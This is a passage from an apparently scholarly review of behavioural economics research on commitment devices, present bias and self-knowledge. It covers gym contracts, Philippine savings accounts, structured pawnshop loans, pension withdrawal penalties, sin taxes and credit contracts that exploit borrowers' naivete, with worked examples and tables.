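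Most of them also kept to their plans. Of 42 people who put money in the penalty account and received their chosen allocation, only one withdrew early. That is far better than in John's savings experiment, where most people defaulted. But the sums here were small and came from the researchers, and the accounts paid much more interest than a bank would.

Restrictions seem to be more popular than penalties in other studies too. Carrera and colleagues collected 33 studies of the demand for devices that offer no financial gain. On average, 45 per cent of people accepted a device that removed options, and 37 per cent accepted one that imposed a penalty. When people had to risk their own money, the figures were 42 and 22 per cent. These averages combine studies of cigarettes, homework and savings, so they are only a rough guide. Some restrictions are also unpopular. Karlan and Linden (2025), in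 *Loose knots*, found that schoolchildren in Uganda saved more when they could withdraw cash than when they received a voucher for school expenses. The voucher limited what the money could buy, which may do little for someone whose difficulty is waiting.

### People who commit to more and to less

Carrera and colleagues then asked whether people who accept a commitment device understand what they are choosing. Gym members in their study chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. Members in the first two rounds also considered targets of 8 and 16 visits. A member can only lose money by choosing the conditional payment, so the standard interpretation is that she wants the threat of losing the $80 to make her go.

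By that standard, many of the gym's members were self-aware. The conditional payment was chosen by 64 per cent of members at a target of 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16. Carrera and colleagues randomly assigned the 12-visit version to some members, and it raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not.

But they also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to members who stayed below the target. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted it. At each target, 43 to 47 per cent of the people who accepted the contract to go more often also accepted the contract to go less often, though nobody can want both as a means of self-control. Members who accepted either contract were more likely to accept the other.

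Careless reading doesn't explain these choices well. Members who expected to make many visits rated their chances of success as better under the contract to go more and worse under the contract to go less, which they would not have done if they had confused the two. This was true even of members who accepted both. Excluding everyone who failed a test of attention or comprehension, or who chose to receive nothing rather than a sum of money, reduced the share accepting contracts to go less only from 31 to 30 per cent.

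Carrera and colleagues suggest instead that people find such contracts hard to value and make errors in both directions, or that they like to say yes to offers. When few people have a good reason to accept, errors increase the number who do. If 5 per cent of people really want a contract and 10 per cent of all choices are mistakes, 14 per cent will accept it, most of them by mistake.

Few people probably had a good reason, because the future is uncertain. In a simple version of the model, with a single visit whose cost is uniformly distributed, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any contract of this kind if the visit would cost more than it is worth at least 20 per cent of the time. Greater self-knowledge can even make a contract less appealing. A member who thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the target expects to forfeit $16. If she learns that the chance is 60 per cent,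 she expects to forfeit $32.

This may be why the information about overoptimism made members 8 percentage points less likely to take up contracts to go more often, even though it increased the amount they would pay to change their own behaviour. Members with the most inflated forecasts were also slightly more likely to accept a contract. Those who chose the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and β̂ of 0.81, close to the whole group's 0.55 and 0.84.

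### What the contracts did for welfare

About 35 per cent of the members who took a contract missed the target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the 12-visit contract reduced the long-run welfare of those who chose it by $18.69 each, even after counting the benefits of the extra exercise. The losses from the other two contracts were about $8 and $11.

Part of this loss is money kept by whoever runs the scheme. If that money is returned to the members as a group, the contracts do a little good overall because people exercise more, but a plain reward does much better. Offering the 12-visit contract raised average attendance by 1.22 visits across all members, including those who declined it. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would achieve the same increase, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that the health benefits would exceed the cost of the extra effort by $4.39 per person.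 The best per-visit payment would be $7.54, with a net gain of $9.36 per person.

The payment has an advantage because of how the two schemes distribute effort. The figures leave out money that merely changes hands, so the advantage doesn't come from the payment being a gift. A payment encourages every member a little every day. A contract affects only the people who accept it, and they are not the ones with the most to gain. It also has most of its effect near the end of the four weeks, when members who have put off their visits must go on inconvenient days. The payment doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of their own behaviour either, although somebody has to fund it and choose its size.

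These results count against one family of contracts, not commitment in general. A contract with an all-or-nothing target is particularly demanding, because missing the target by one visit brings the same penalty as never going. The estimates also depend on a model of the members' motives and on the long-run standard of welfare.

### Reading self-knowledge from take-up

Accepting a device is therefore poor evidence about the person who accepts it. This is true even of members who accepted the contract to go more and refused the contract to go less. Carrera and colleagues found that these members did not value changing their own behaviour any more than the others did. Other studies they review give mixed results. In some, people with a stronger measured bias are more likely to accept a device. In others the link is weak or runs the other way, and John found that people who seemed more naive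 were less likely to accept a commitment to save. In one experiment with unpleasant tasks, 33 per cent of participants showed present bias but 59 per cent accepted a commitment.

Comparing groups that face different terms is more informative. The savers put more money in an account when it was stricter, and the errors that lead people to accept both kinds of gym contract would not obviously cause that. This is reasonable evidence that some people know they need help and prefer a ban to a mild penalty. It does not identify these people or show that they know how strong their bias is.

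Repeated choices may also help. Carrera and colleagues point to an experiment by Supreet Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose contracts that penalised low output. Workers who showed signs of inconsistency were more likely to choose these contracts, but only after repeated experience with them.

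## What happened when restrictions and penalties were tried in the field?

Many people accept commitment devices by mistake, so a trial has to follow them after they sign up. John followed 913 people in the Philippines, nearly all of them women, who each faced a large expense such as school fees or house repairs. Bank marketers visited them, helped them plan to save for it in equal instalments over three to six months, and offered them a free ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos (about $2.40).

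John had randomly divided these people into three groups. The marketers offered half the people an instalment account, which penalised missed deposits. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed her account, took a fee for charity and returned the rest. She chose the fee when she signed up, with a minimum of 150 pesos, or 250 if her savings goal was above 2,500. For comparison, the median household earned 2,125 pesos a week.

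The marketers offered another quarter an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had chosen. It required no deposits after the opening balance. The remaining quarter, the control group, received only the plan and the ordinary account.

| | Instalment account with a penalty | Account with a withdrawal restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
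| Effect of the offer on average bank savings by the goal date | +429 pesos | +148 pesos |
| What clients did after opening the account | 45% completed the plan, 55% defaulted | 21% deposited again, 79% did not |

The control group saved an average of 27 pesos. The savings effects in the table are averages over everyone who received an offer, including those who declined it. If the offers affected only the people who accepted, the instalment account raised their savings by an average of 1,392 pesos and the restricted account by 303. Both offers made people more likely to buy what they were saving for, by 12 and 13 percentage points. However, people offered the restricted account were 12 points more likely than the control group to borrow for the purchase.

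Of the instalment account's 114 clients, 51 made every payment. The other 63 defaulted, and 35 of those never made a deposit after the opening balance. The fee took everything that 31 of the defaulters had put in.

### How large the penalty had to be

John's model shows how a client could choose a penalty that is too small. A person earns 1 in each of two periods and wants to buy something that costs p, which is more than 1, and is worth b to her. She therefore has to save p − 1 in the first period. In each period, there is a probability λ that she loses her income. The smallest sufficient penalty for failing to save is

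D* = (p − 1) − β × [λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)(b − 1)]

The first term is what she gives up today by saving, and the term in square brackets is what she gains tomorrow. If she loses tomorrow's income, she still has her savings to spend. Otherwise, she can buy something worth b instead of spending an income of 1. The penalty must be at least today's loss minus β times tomorrow's gain. When she chooses the penalty in advance, she uses β̂ instead of β, so an optimistic client chooses too small a penalty.

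Suppose a client wants to make a purchase that costs 1.8 and is worth 1.9, her income fails three times in ten, and her β is 0.5. The smallest sufficient penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.37. If she believes her β is 0.8 (β̂ = 0.8), she would choose a penalty of about 0.10 and then default.

A larger penalty costs more to set up in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, whereas in John's it is riskier, because a client who loses her income has to pay it even if she wanted to save. In this example, a fully sophisticated client expects to lose 0.3 × 0.365, or about 0.11, in this way and to gain only 0.7² × 0.1, or about 0.05, from the purchase, so she turns the account down. The client with a β̂ of 0.8 expects to lose only 0.03 and accepts it. The people most at risk in this model are therefore those who barely recognise their problem, while those who almost know its full size tend to turn the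 account down.

A bank could set a minimum penalty to help clients, but John shows this can also do harm. In the example, a minimum of 0.2 would deter the client with a β̂ of 0.8, which is good for her because she would have defaulted. With a minimum of 0.15, she would still accept and still default, but she would lose 0.15 instead of 0.10. If her income failed only one time in ten, she would accept a minimum of 0.4, which would be large enough to make her save. A fully sophisticated client never gains from a minimum, because she already chooses the right penalty.

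The bank's minimum fee for defaulting may have been too low to help many clients. Eighty per cent of clients chose the lowest fee allowed for their goal. Any client who would have chosen a lower fee, but defaulted anyway, lost more money because of the minimum.

### Did clients underestimate their temptation?

Small fees and quick defaults fit the theory that clients misjudged themselves, but other mistakes could produce them too. John therefore measured both present bias and awareness of temptation before she offered anyone an account. She counted about 17 per cent of people as present-biased because they demanded more money to wait a month starting now than to wait a month starting later. To measure awareness, she asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to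 use. The median gap between the answers was two vouchers.

Present bias alone didn't predict who accepted the instalment account. Among present-biased people, each extra voucher in the gap made acceptance about 7 percentage points less likely. Those who accepted chose a fee about 22 pesos higher for each extra voucher. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to accept and then default. These results match the model, in which people who underestimate their bias sign up for weak penalties and people who recognise it either choose stronger ones or decline.

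The evidence is only suggestive. Only 22 per cent of the defaulters counted as present-biased, not much more than in the whole sample, so the bias John measured cannot account for most of the defaults. She suspects her questions missed many biased people, because more than a third of the sample always chose the earlier payment. The result on fees comes from only 109 clients, all of whom had chosen to open the account.

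Clients' later choices also suggest that some of them had made a mistake. When the marketers returned to offer a second round, 71 per cent of those who had defaulted did not sign up, compared with 35 per cent of those who had succeeded. Present-biased clients who had reported little temptation were especially unlikely to sign up again. Clients may therefore have learned something about themselves from defaulting, although some may have learned only that they disliked the account.

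### Other reasons for defaulting

The timing of the defaults doesn't fit bad luck. If emergencies struck at random, clients would have dropped out at a steady rate, but 31 per cent of them stopped right after the opening balance. In the final survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of less than 3 per cent a week. A tropical storm hit the region in early December, but 41 accounts had already defaulted. Even if some clients were much more prone to emergencies than others, many would have had to face one about every third week to explain the early defaults, and nobody in the survey reported more than about one every five weeks.

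John also considers whether clients defaulted because they overestimated their income or found the bank inconvenient to reach. Those who defaulted had not overestimated their income significantly more than those who succeeded, and distance from the branch did not predict default. But distance is a rough measure of inconvenience, and it does not measure how many clients forgot.

The marketers earned a small commission, so they might have talked people into opening accounts. To limit this, John gave clients a week between signing the contract and paying the opening balance, and 45 of the 159 who signed dropped out at this stage. People who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to accept, so it is less likely that the marketers had misled confused clients. But those people were also more likely to default, so understanding the account did not guarantee a good choice.

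Family conflict is harder to rule out. Clients with less say over household decisions defaulted more often, and John accepts that arguments over money may have caused some of the defaults. These clients were no less likely to open an account and chose similar fees, so they probably did not foresee the conflict. If so, they also failed to predict their own saving, but because they misjudged other people rather than temptation.

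A client who knew her present bias exactly could still choose too small a fee if she overlooked a practical obstacle. The fee would be just large enough to overcome the temptation, so any extra difficulty would make her default. John replies that if most clients were like this, present-biased people who were more aware of temptation would have accepted the account more often, but they accepted it less often. John's explanation therefore fits the data better than any single rival explanation, as far as her measure of awareness can be trusted.

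### Two accounts that bind different acts

The trial cannot show whether restrictions work better than penalties, because the two accounts targeted different acts. The instalment account penalised clients for failing to deposit money, while the restricted account stopped them from withdrawing it. The restriction worked as intended on money already in the account but did not address deposits, so it did not fail when 79 per cent of the restricted clients made no further deposits.

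The accounts also seem to have attracted clients for different reasons. Clients were more likely to choose the restricted account if relatives and friends often asked them for money, or if they had more say in household decisions. Neither factor predicted who chose the instalment account. Some clients probably wanted the restriction to protect their savings from others rather than from themselves.

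Even the restricted account could work like a penalty. Of its 92 clients, 39 chose to lock their money away until they had saved a certain amount. If they stopped saving, they could not withdraw their opening balance, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts would eventually use it up. The other 53 chose a date and could get their money back then, however little they had saved. A restriction with an end date is much safer for someone who overestimates how much they will save.

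A cleaner test would assign people to either a ban or a penalty on the same act and then compare their long-run welfare, but no field trial appears to have done this. The experiment by Beshears and colleagues with Freedom Accounts and Goal Accounts comes closest, but its main results concern how much money people were willing to lock away. Almost nobody withdrew early from the penalty account, so the experiment offers little evidence about which device better protects people who misjudge how tempted they will be.

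### Following through and being better off

Without such a trial, the next best evidence is a comparison of separate studies. John collected trials of commitment devices and recorded how many people who accepted each device followed through. The table shows some of these trials alongside her own instalment account.

| Device | Share of users who followed through | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|
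| Bet on losing weight | 20% | their stake, $143 on average |
| Savings that smokers forfeit if they fail a nicotine test | 34% | their savings |
| John's instalment account | 45% | a fee of 150 to 300 pesos |
| Pledge not to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 63% | their stake, $58 on average |
| Pay cut for missing a work target | 97% | half of the day's earnings |
| Account that blocks withdrawals | 10% reached their target amount, 50% deposited again | access to their savings |
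| Harvest income paid straight into a restricted account | automatic | nothing |
| No access to a distracting story during a task | automatic | nothing |

In the first three trials, most people failed and incurred the penalty. The work contract in Supreet Kaur and colleagues' data-entry experiment did much better. The employer set a large penalty, and workers chose only the target, usually a cautious one. They didn't have to judge how large a penalty they needed, which people get wrong in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. But the tasks and the people also differed in many other ways, so the size of the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

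A restriction ensures that people follow through only if it covers the act that would break their plan. The account that blocks withdrawals, which Nava Ashraf and colleagues tested in an earlier trial in the Philippines, raised savings by 81 per cent on average, but half of its clients made no deposit after the opening balance. Of the 62 clients who chose a target amount, six reached it within a year. The account left clients free to break their plan by not depositing. The harvest scheme, which Lasse Brune and colleagues tested with farmers in Malawi, removed this option by sending the money to the account automatically.

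Automatic follow-through doesn't necessarily make people better off. A farmer who can't break a savings plan may need the money for something urgent, which the follow-through rate doesn't measure. Only 5.5 per cent of the farmers accepted the scheme, so its perfect follow-through rate comes from a small, willing group.

Penalties can also help people who do not fully succeed. In the trial that Xavier Giné and colleagues ran with smokers, 11 per cent accepted the offer, and 66 per cent of those who accepted failed the nicotine test and lost an average of 277 pesos. Yet the offer raised the quit rate among everyone who received it by 3 percentage points. If it affected only those who accepted, it raised their quit rate by about 27 points. The health benefits for those who quit could easily outweigh the money the others lost. Some who failed the test may also have smoked less while they were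 trying.

John makes a similar calculation for her own trial. The 63 defaulters paid 11,370 pesos in fees. The successful clients' gains would cover these losses if each of the 51 got a net benefit worth at least 223 pesos from reaching the savings goal, which is about 8 per cent of what they were saving on average. The account may therefore well have done more good than harm overall, but the people who gained did not compensate those who lost.

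### A penalty for people who would have refused it

In these trials, people chose whether to use a device, so the results provide little evidence about those who turned it down. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied both groups through an experiment with about 4,500 customers at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City. A customer hands over gold jewellery and borrows 70 per cent of its value for 90 days, at 7 per cent interest a month. Under the usual contract, she can repay whenever she likes. If she has not repaid or renewed the loan within 15 days of the end of the term, she loses the jewellery and any payments she has made.

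The researchers designed a second contract, which divided the loan into three monthly payments and charged a 2 per cent fee on any late payment. The fee was a small penalty rather than a ban, and the lender could collect it only from borrowers who eventually repaid. Each day, a computer randomly assigned a branch to offer only the usual contract, only the second contract or a choice between them.

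Only 11 per cent of borrowers who had a choice chose the structured contract, but it helped borrowers considerably when they were required to use it. The share of loans that ended in default fell by 7.7 percentage points, from 44 per cent under the usual contract. The average cost of a loan, counting interest, fees and lost jewellery, fell by 183 pesos, from 942. Borrowers paid 32 pesos more in fees, but 124 pesos less in interest, and they lost 91 pesos less in jewellery.

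The design also allows an estimate of how compulsory structure affected borrowers who would have refused it. Loans cost an average of 759 pesos when structure was compulsory and 931 when borrowers could choose. Borrowers who would have chosen structure had the same contract in both groups, so the difference of about 171 pesos must come from the 89 per cent who would have refused it. Dividing by 0.89 gives an average saving of 192 pesos for each of these borrowers. This calculation assumes that the contract works equally well whether or not a borrower chooses it.

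So few people chose structure that it is unclear whether they gained more or less than those who refused. Structure reduced default by an estimated 37 percentage points among choosers and 4 among refusers, but the estimate for choosers could be wrong by more than 40 points in either direction. Choosers may therefore have recognised a real risk of losing their jewellery, even though many who refused could also have saved money.

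Some borrowers may lose money even when the average borrower saves. At least 28 per cent of borrowers saved money under compulsory structure, an estimate that requires no assumptions about which borrowers benefited. DiTraglia and colleagues also used survey answers to look for groups that would have paid more. They estimate that only about 1 per cent of those who would have refused structure belong to such groups, although individuals in the other groups may still have lost money.

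The fee appears to have been essential. In a separate part of the experiment, borrowers had to promise to follow the same monthly schedule but faced no fee for missing a payment, and this had no clear effect on their costs. It is less certain why such a small fee made so much difference. DiTraglia and colleagues suggest that borrowers may have disliked being formally penalised, or that the fee may have made the deadlines harder to ignore.

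### Present bias or overconfidence?

The evidence didn't support naive present bias as the reason so many borrowers refused something that would have saved them money. If it were the reason, structure should have offered larger savings to present-biased refusers than to other refusers. It would have saved present-biased refusers an estimated 87 pesos and the others 202, though the difference could be due to chance. Present bias also didn't predict who chose structure.

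Overconfidence fits the results somewhat better. On average, borrowers thought they had a 92 per cent chance of getting their jewellery back, but only 54 per cent of those with the usual contract did. Nearly three-quarters of all borrowers said they were completely certain, yet 42 per cent of the certain borrowers with the usual contract defaulted. Among those who refused the structured contract, it saved the certain borrowers 216 pesos and the others only 46. But this difference, too, could be due to chance, and certainty did not predict who refused.

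DiTraglia and colleagues explain how overconfidence could make an unwanted penalty more effective. The lender can collect a late fee only if the borrower repays. A borrower who is certain of repaying therefore expects a 20-peso fee to cost the full 20 pesos, while one who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects it to cost 12 on average. The certain borrower also sees no risk in paying early, whereas the other worries about losing both the money and the jewellery. So the certain borrower sees little need for the contract but has more reason to keep to its schedule once it applies. Consistent with this, the contract increased early payments most among borrowers who were certain they would repay.

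The two explanations are hard to separate. A naive agent with present bias expects to repay on time and doesn't, so it will also seem overconfident. The survey measured present bias with a few hypothetical questions about money, and DiTraglia and colleagues warn that it may have missed the bias in many people. They regard overconfidence as the better explanation of their results but do not claim to have identified the cause.

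The researchers do not treat lower costs as proof of higher welfare. The structured contract made borrowers find money sooner, and those who would never have paid early gained nothing from the schedule but could still owe fees. When the researchers counted 7 per cent monthly interest on early payments as a cost to borrowers, the average saving fell from 183 pesos to 107. They could not put a monetary value on the stress of having to meet the deadlines.

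## What changes when a government or a firm sets the rule?

The pawnshop's compulsory payment schedule saved money even for customers who would have refused it. But an outsider who sets a rule usually knows less about the agent's needs than she does, and a firm may profit from her mistakes.

### Early withdrawals from a pension

Governments restrict and penalise early access to pensions. Americans who withdraw retirement savings before age 59½ pay a 10 per cent penalty. Until the rules changed in the 2010s, Britain made many savers turn their pension into a guaranteed income, and charged a 55 per cent tax to anyone who took out more than a quarter of the pot.

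In *Commitment and partial naïveté*, Andersen, Bhattacharya and Liu (2023) ask whether a stiffer penalty is always better for a saver who underestimates her present bias. An earlier version, *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents* (Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya, 2020), sets out the model in full. A middle-aged woman saves in two accounts, one that pays out in early retirement and one that pays out in late retirement. In early retirement she can withdraw from the second account, but she loses a share τ of whatever she takes. The model has no emergencies, so present bias is her only reason to withdraw early.

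If the planner divides her savings as she thinks best, an extra unit is worth the same to her in either period. In early retirement, she gets 1 − τ from a unit she takes out and values a unit she leaves in at β, so she leaves the account alone if the penalty τ is at least 1 − β. In middle age, however, she believes that a penalty of 1 − β̂ is enough. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example, β is 0.3, so she needs a penalty of 70 per cent. If her β̂ is 0.8, she thinks 20 per cent is enough.

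Raising a penalty that is too low to stop her has two opposing effects. The substitution effect is that withdrawing becomes more expensive, so she withdraws less. At the margin, she is indifferent between leaving a unit in the account and spending what remains of it after the penalty. Because she counts only β of the later benefit, spending it now gives her only β times as much well-being as leaving it would. Each unit that stays in the account is therefore a long-run gain of 1 − β. The income effect is that she loses more on everything she still withdraws. If she withdraws x, a small increase in τ helps her only if

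(1 − β) × (fall in x per unit increase in τ) > x × β/(1 − τ)

In an invented example, a fully naive saver with β = 0.3 has put aside 100 to spend over two periods. Her well-being in each period is the square root of what she spends, so she plans to spend 50 in each.

| Penalty rate | Early withdrawal | Lost to the penalty | Spent in early retirement | Spent in late retirement | Long-run welfare |
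|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7 | 0 | 91.7 | 8.3 | 12.45 |
| 10% | 40.4 | 4.0 | 86.4 | 9.6 | 12.39 |
| 20% | 38.6 | 7.7 | 80.9 | 11.4 | 12.37 |
| 40% | 32.6 | 13.0 | 69.6 | 17.4 | 12.51 |
| 60% | 17.9 | 10.7 | 57.1 | 32.1 | 13.23 |
| 70%, or a ban | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

She does better than with free access only if the penalty exceeds about 36 per cent. The loss from a weak penalty is small compared with the gain from a strong one. The loss also depends on her preferences. If her well-being were the logarithm of her spending, every increase in the penalty would help.

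A partially naive saver may also respond to a stiffer penalty by dropping a precaution. With a β̂ of 0.8, she sees that a 10 per cent penalty won't protect her savings. She therefore puts about 56 in the early account and 44 in the late one, because giving her later self the extra money is cheaper than letting her later self pay a penalty to withdraw it. Her later self still withdraws more than she expects, and she ends at 12.43. At 20 per cent, she believes her savings are safe, so she returns to an even split and ends at 12.37.

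For a standard family of utility functions, Liu and colleagues prove that raising the penalty always helps a fully sophisticated saver until it is high enough to protect the plan. They also find that when penalties are weak, a somewhat naive saver can do better than a sophisticated one. One likely reason is that the middle-aged self is also present-biased and already saves too little. If she foresees that her later self will raid the account, she may save even less.

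In this model a ban never does worse than a penalty, and it does better than any penalty below 1 − β. The government can also impose a ban without estimating β. A 10 per cent penalty is enough only for savers with a β of at least 0.9, and the average β is lower than that in all six studies Carrera and colleagues list. A 55 per cent penalty would be enough in four of them. A ban does this well only because nobody in the model needs the money early. If some people do, the best rule depends on how their needs are distributed, as it did for minimum-savings rules.

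### Taxes that consumers get back

A ban on potato chips is harder to justify than a ban on early withdrawals, because some people are right to buy chips. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Studying Optimal Paternalism, Illustrated by a Model of Sin Taxes*, proposed treating such cases as a design problem, in which the analyst specifies how many people make errors, which tools the government has and what it can observe, and then looks for the policy with the best results.

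*Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005) sets out a simple model. A bag of chips gives immediate pleasure v, costs p and does later harm c. A person should buy it if v is greater than c + p. A present-biased person discounts both the price and the harm by a factor β, and so buys if v is greater than β(c + p). A tax of t raises this threshold to β(c + p + t). As with early withdrawals in Beshears and colleagues' model, a single rate would be ideal if everyone had the same β.

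The government's problem is harder when some people have no bias and it can't tell who they are. Suppose price and harm total 10, and pleasure is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20. Four in five people have a β of 0.5, and the rest have no bias. The government charges a tax of 2 and divides the proceeds equally.

| | Buys when pleasure exceeds | Effect of changed choices | Refund minus tax paid | Overall change |
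|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (β = 0.5) | 6 instead of 5 | +0.225 | −0.12 | +0.105 |
| Unbiased | 12 instead of 10 | −0.10 | +0.48 | +0.38 |

The tax stops biased people from making purchases that bring between 5 and 6 in pleasure but cost 10, so each one avoided leaves them better off by more than 4. Unbiased people give up purchases worth between 10 and 12 to them, on which they would have gained at most 2. The benefit is even larger relative to the harm when the tax is small. Halving the tax to 1 roughly halves the benefit to biased people but cuts the harm to unbiased people to a quarter. Economists call the benefit first-order and the harm second-order.

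The refund also moves money to unbiased people, because they buy less and so pay less tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) show in *Optimal sin taxes* that such a tax can leave everybody better off, as it does here. But if only half the people in the example were biased, a tax of 2 would still raise average welfare, while each biased person would end up 0.075 worse off because more of the refund would go to unbiased people.

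How the government returns the money therefore matters. NBER's *Sin Taxes*, a summary of later research, points out that poorer people consume more of these goods, so the tax increases inequality unless the refund favours them. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, find that voters in most cases choose a tax that is too low.

A ban raises no money to compensate the people it harms. In this example, it would leave each unbiased person worse off by 2.5 and each biased person worse off by about 1.9, since even biased people make many purchases that are worth making. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that a simple ban is rarely the best policy.

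Biased people may still do better under a ban than under a refunded tax. If pleasure ranges only from 4 to 12, a ban raises their welfare from −1.3 to 0 and lowers that of unbiased people by 0.25 each. A refunded tax of 10 would make biased people buy exactly when they should, and average welfare would be 0.2, compared with 0 under the ban. But biased people would pay more in tax than they got back and would end at −0.25, while unbiased people would stop buying and receive a refund of 2 each. A government that cared mainly about biased people would choose the ban.

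O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest that the government could use people's good intentions by setting a high tax on chips and selling a licence that exempts the holder from it in future. Suppose everyone knows how much they will enjoy chips next month. Someone whose pleasure will be 14 should buy chips, so the licence is worth having. Someone whose pleasure will be 6 doesn't want a licence. If she is naive, she expects not to buy chips anyway, and if she is sophisticated, she wants the tax to stop her. A licence costing one cent would therefore separate the two groups, whatever their β̂.

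This works less well when people misjudge their future tastes. Someone who is hungry when she buys the licence may overestimate how much she will enjoy chips later. A licence also doesn't help someone who underestimates how much chips harm her health, because she makes that mistake when she buys the licence as well as at the shop.

### What a planner would have to know

These calculations assume that the government knows how tastes and biases vary. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, doubt that a government can know this. The value of narrowing people's choices depends on how often they choose badly and how much they lose when they do. Someone who buys chips every day may have a strong bias or may just like chips a lot. An analyst can't separate the bias from the taste using her purchase records without assuming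 one of them.

They illustrate the problem with a choice between two options, A and B, each of which either works or fails for a given person. Suppose a planner knows that A would work for 60 per cent of people and B for 50 per cent. Requiring everyone to take A succeeds for 60 per cent, while letting people choose could succeed for anywhere between 10 and 100 per cent. If people always choose well, they succeed whenever at least one option works, which could be true for everyone. If they always choose badly, they succeed only when both work, which could be true for as few as 10 per cent.

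More precise success rates wouldn't help the planner decide between a mandate and free choice, because the range of possible results under free choice extends both above and below the result of the better mandate unless one of the options works for everyone or for no one. The planner also has to know who benefits from which option and how well people recognise it. Manski and Sheshinski apply this to the earliest age at which people can draw a pension. A higher age prevents some people from retiring too soon through shortsightedness, but it hurts workers with good reasons to stop, such as poor health.

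The argument counts against confident claims for any policy, including free choice, because a planner with the same ignorance cannot show that people are choosing well. It weakens the case for a small refunded tax less than the case for a ban. The government needs to know the whole distribution of tastes and errors to choose the best tax, but a small tax raises average welfare as long as some people consume too much and nobody consumes too little. To justify a ban, the government must also know that few people have a good reason to consume. Even the condition for a small tax could fail if some people avoid a harmless product because they exaggerate its dangers.

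### Lenders who profit from the mistake

A lender can know a good deal about how borrowers behave and has reason to use that knowledge. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a competitive market in which borrowers underestimate their present bias. A borrower takes out a loan and repays it in two instalments, choosing how to split the repayment between them when the first is due. Borrowers never default, and lenders can borrow at zero interest. The borrower's long-run welfare is the value of the loan minus the burden of repaying it.

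In an invented example, repaying x dollars at once imposes a burden of x²/200. The best loan is then 200 dollars, repaid in two instalments of 100. Each instalment imposes a burden of 50, so the borrower's welfare is 200 − 100 = 100. A sophisticated borrower gets this loan, because a lender that offered her anything worse would lose her to a competitor.

The lender offers a different contract to a borrower with β = 0.5 who underestimates her bias, lending her 300 with two ways to repay.

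| | First repayment | Second repayment | Burden as she plans | Burden when the first repayment is due | Full burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 173 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Late plan | 100 | 200 | 50 + 200β̂ | 150 | 250 |

She expects to choose the early plan whenever β̂ is above 0.5. That plan looks like a bargain because she would repay only 173 of the 300 she borrowed and end at 150. When the first repayment is due, she finds the two plans equally burdensome, so the lender can make the late one slightly more attractive, and she takes it and ends at 50. She pays 73 less at first but owes 200 later, so the delay costs her about 127.

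This penalty also explains why she borrows too much. She takes the larger loan because she expects repaying it to be a burden of 150 rather than 250. Competition drives the lender's profit to zero but doesn't protect her, because lenders compete on the plan she expects to follow.

As with penalties that agents choose for themselves, a small misjudgement causes the full loss. A borrower with a β̂ of 0.51 gets the same contract as a fully naive one. She does better, ending at about 94, if she sees a 50 per cent chance that her bias is at least as strong as it really is, because the lender can then mislead her less. Overestimating her bias does not harm her in this market, because lenders can't profit from that mistake.

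Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for small delays. A contract would have to let the borrower postpone any amount at a single interest rate. In the example, a borrower with a β̂ of 0.55 would then borrow about 206. She would expect her first repayment to be 105 but actually pay 102, a mistake that hardly affects her, and her welfare would be 99.9 instead of 50. Each dollar she postponed would still add almost two dollars to the second repayment, but a small delay could no longer move her from a cheap plan to a very expensive one.

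They prove that this rule helps borrowers whose self-knowledge is close enough to accurate. In the example, even a fully naive borrower gains, ending at about 98, but very naive borrowers can still make large mistakes under a single interest rate. A cap on interest rates may help them, but it would harm sophisticated borrowers, who want delay to be expensive so that they keep to their plan.

A limit on penalties is harder to defend when lenders can't tell sophisticated borrowers from naive ones. Borrowers of both types who share the same beliefs then sign the same contract, and the penalties that naive borrowers pay subsidise the sophisticated ones. The limit makes sophisticated borrowers worse off, although it raises total welfare if the naive borrowers are not too naive. Both types would oppose the limit when they sign, because they all expect to repay early.

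Heidhues and Kőszegi point to American credit cards that charged no interest if the customer repaid in full within a month, but charged it on every purchase if she left even one dollar unpaid. Many subprime mortgages, which lenders offer to people with weak credit records, soon required payments that borrowers could hardly make, then charged them heavily for replacing the loan. A 2009 law banned interest on card balances that the customer had already repaid on time and required penalty fees to be "reasonable and proportional". Opponents warned that such rules would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but this is a benefit because borrowers were taking on too much debt.

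These contracts are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The theory doesn't easily explain ordinary mortgages, which often had simple repayment terms and little or no penalty for early repayment, although their borrowers were presumably present-biased too.

### Long contracts and changeable borrowers

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* that the harm can shrink as a contract gets longer. Their consumer relies on a firm to spread her income over many periods. In each period she can accept very little now for a large reward later, or take more now and give up much of the reward. She always expects to make the sacrifice next time, then postpones it again. As a result, her consumption stays level until the last period, when she can no longer postpone.

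A naive consumer's optimism partly cancels her bias. If β = 0.5, she gives later well-being only half its weight, but the firm can promise her twice the well-being she will actually get, because it knows she won't choose the option that would deliver what it promised. She therefore gives up as much today for the sake of later periods as an unbiased person would, except for the final period.

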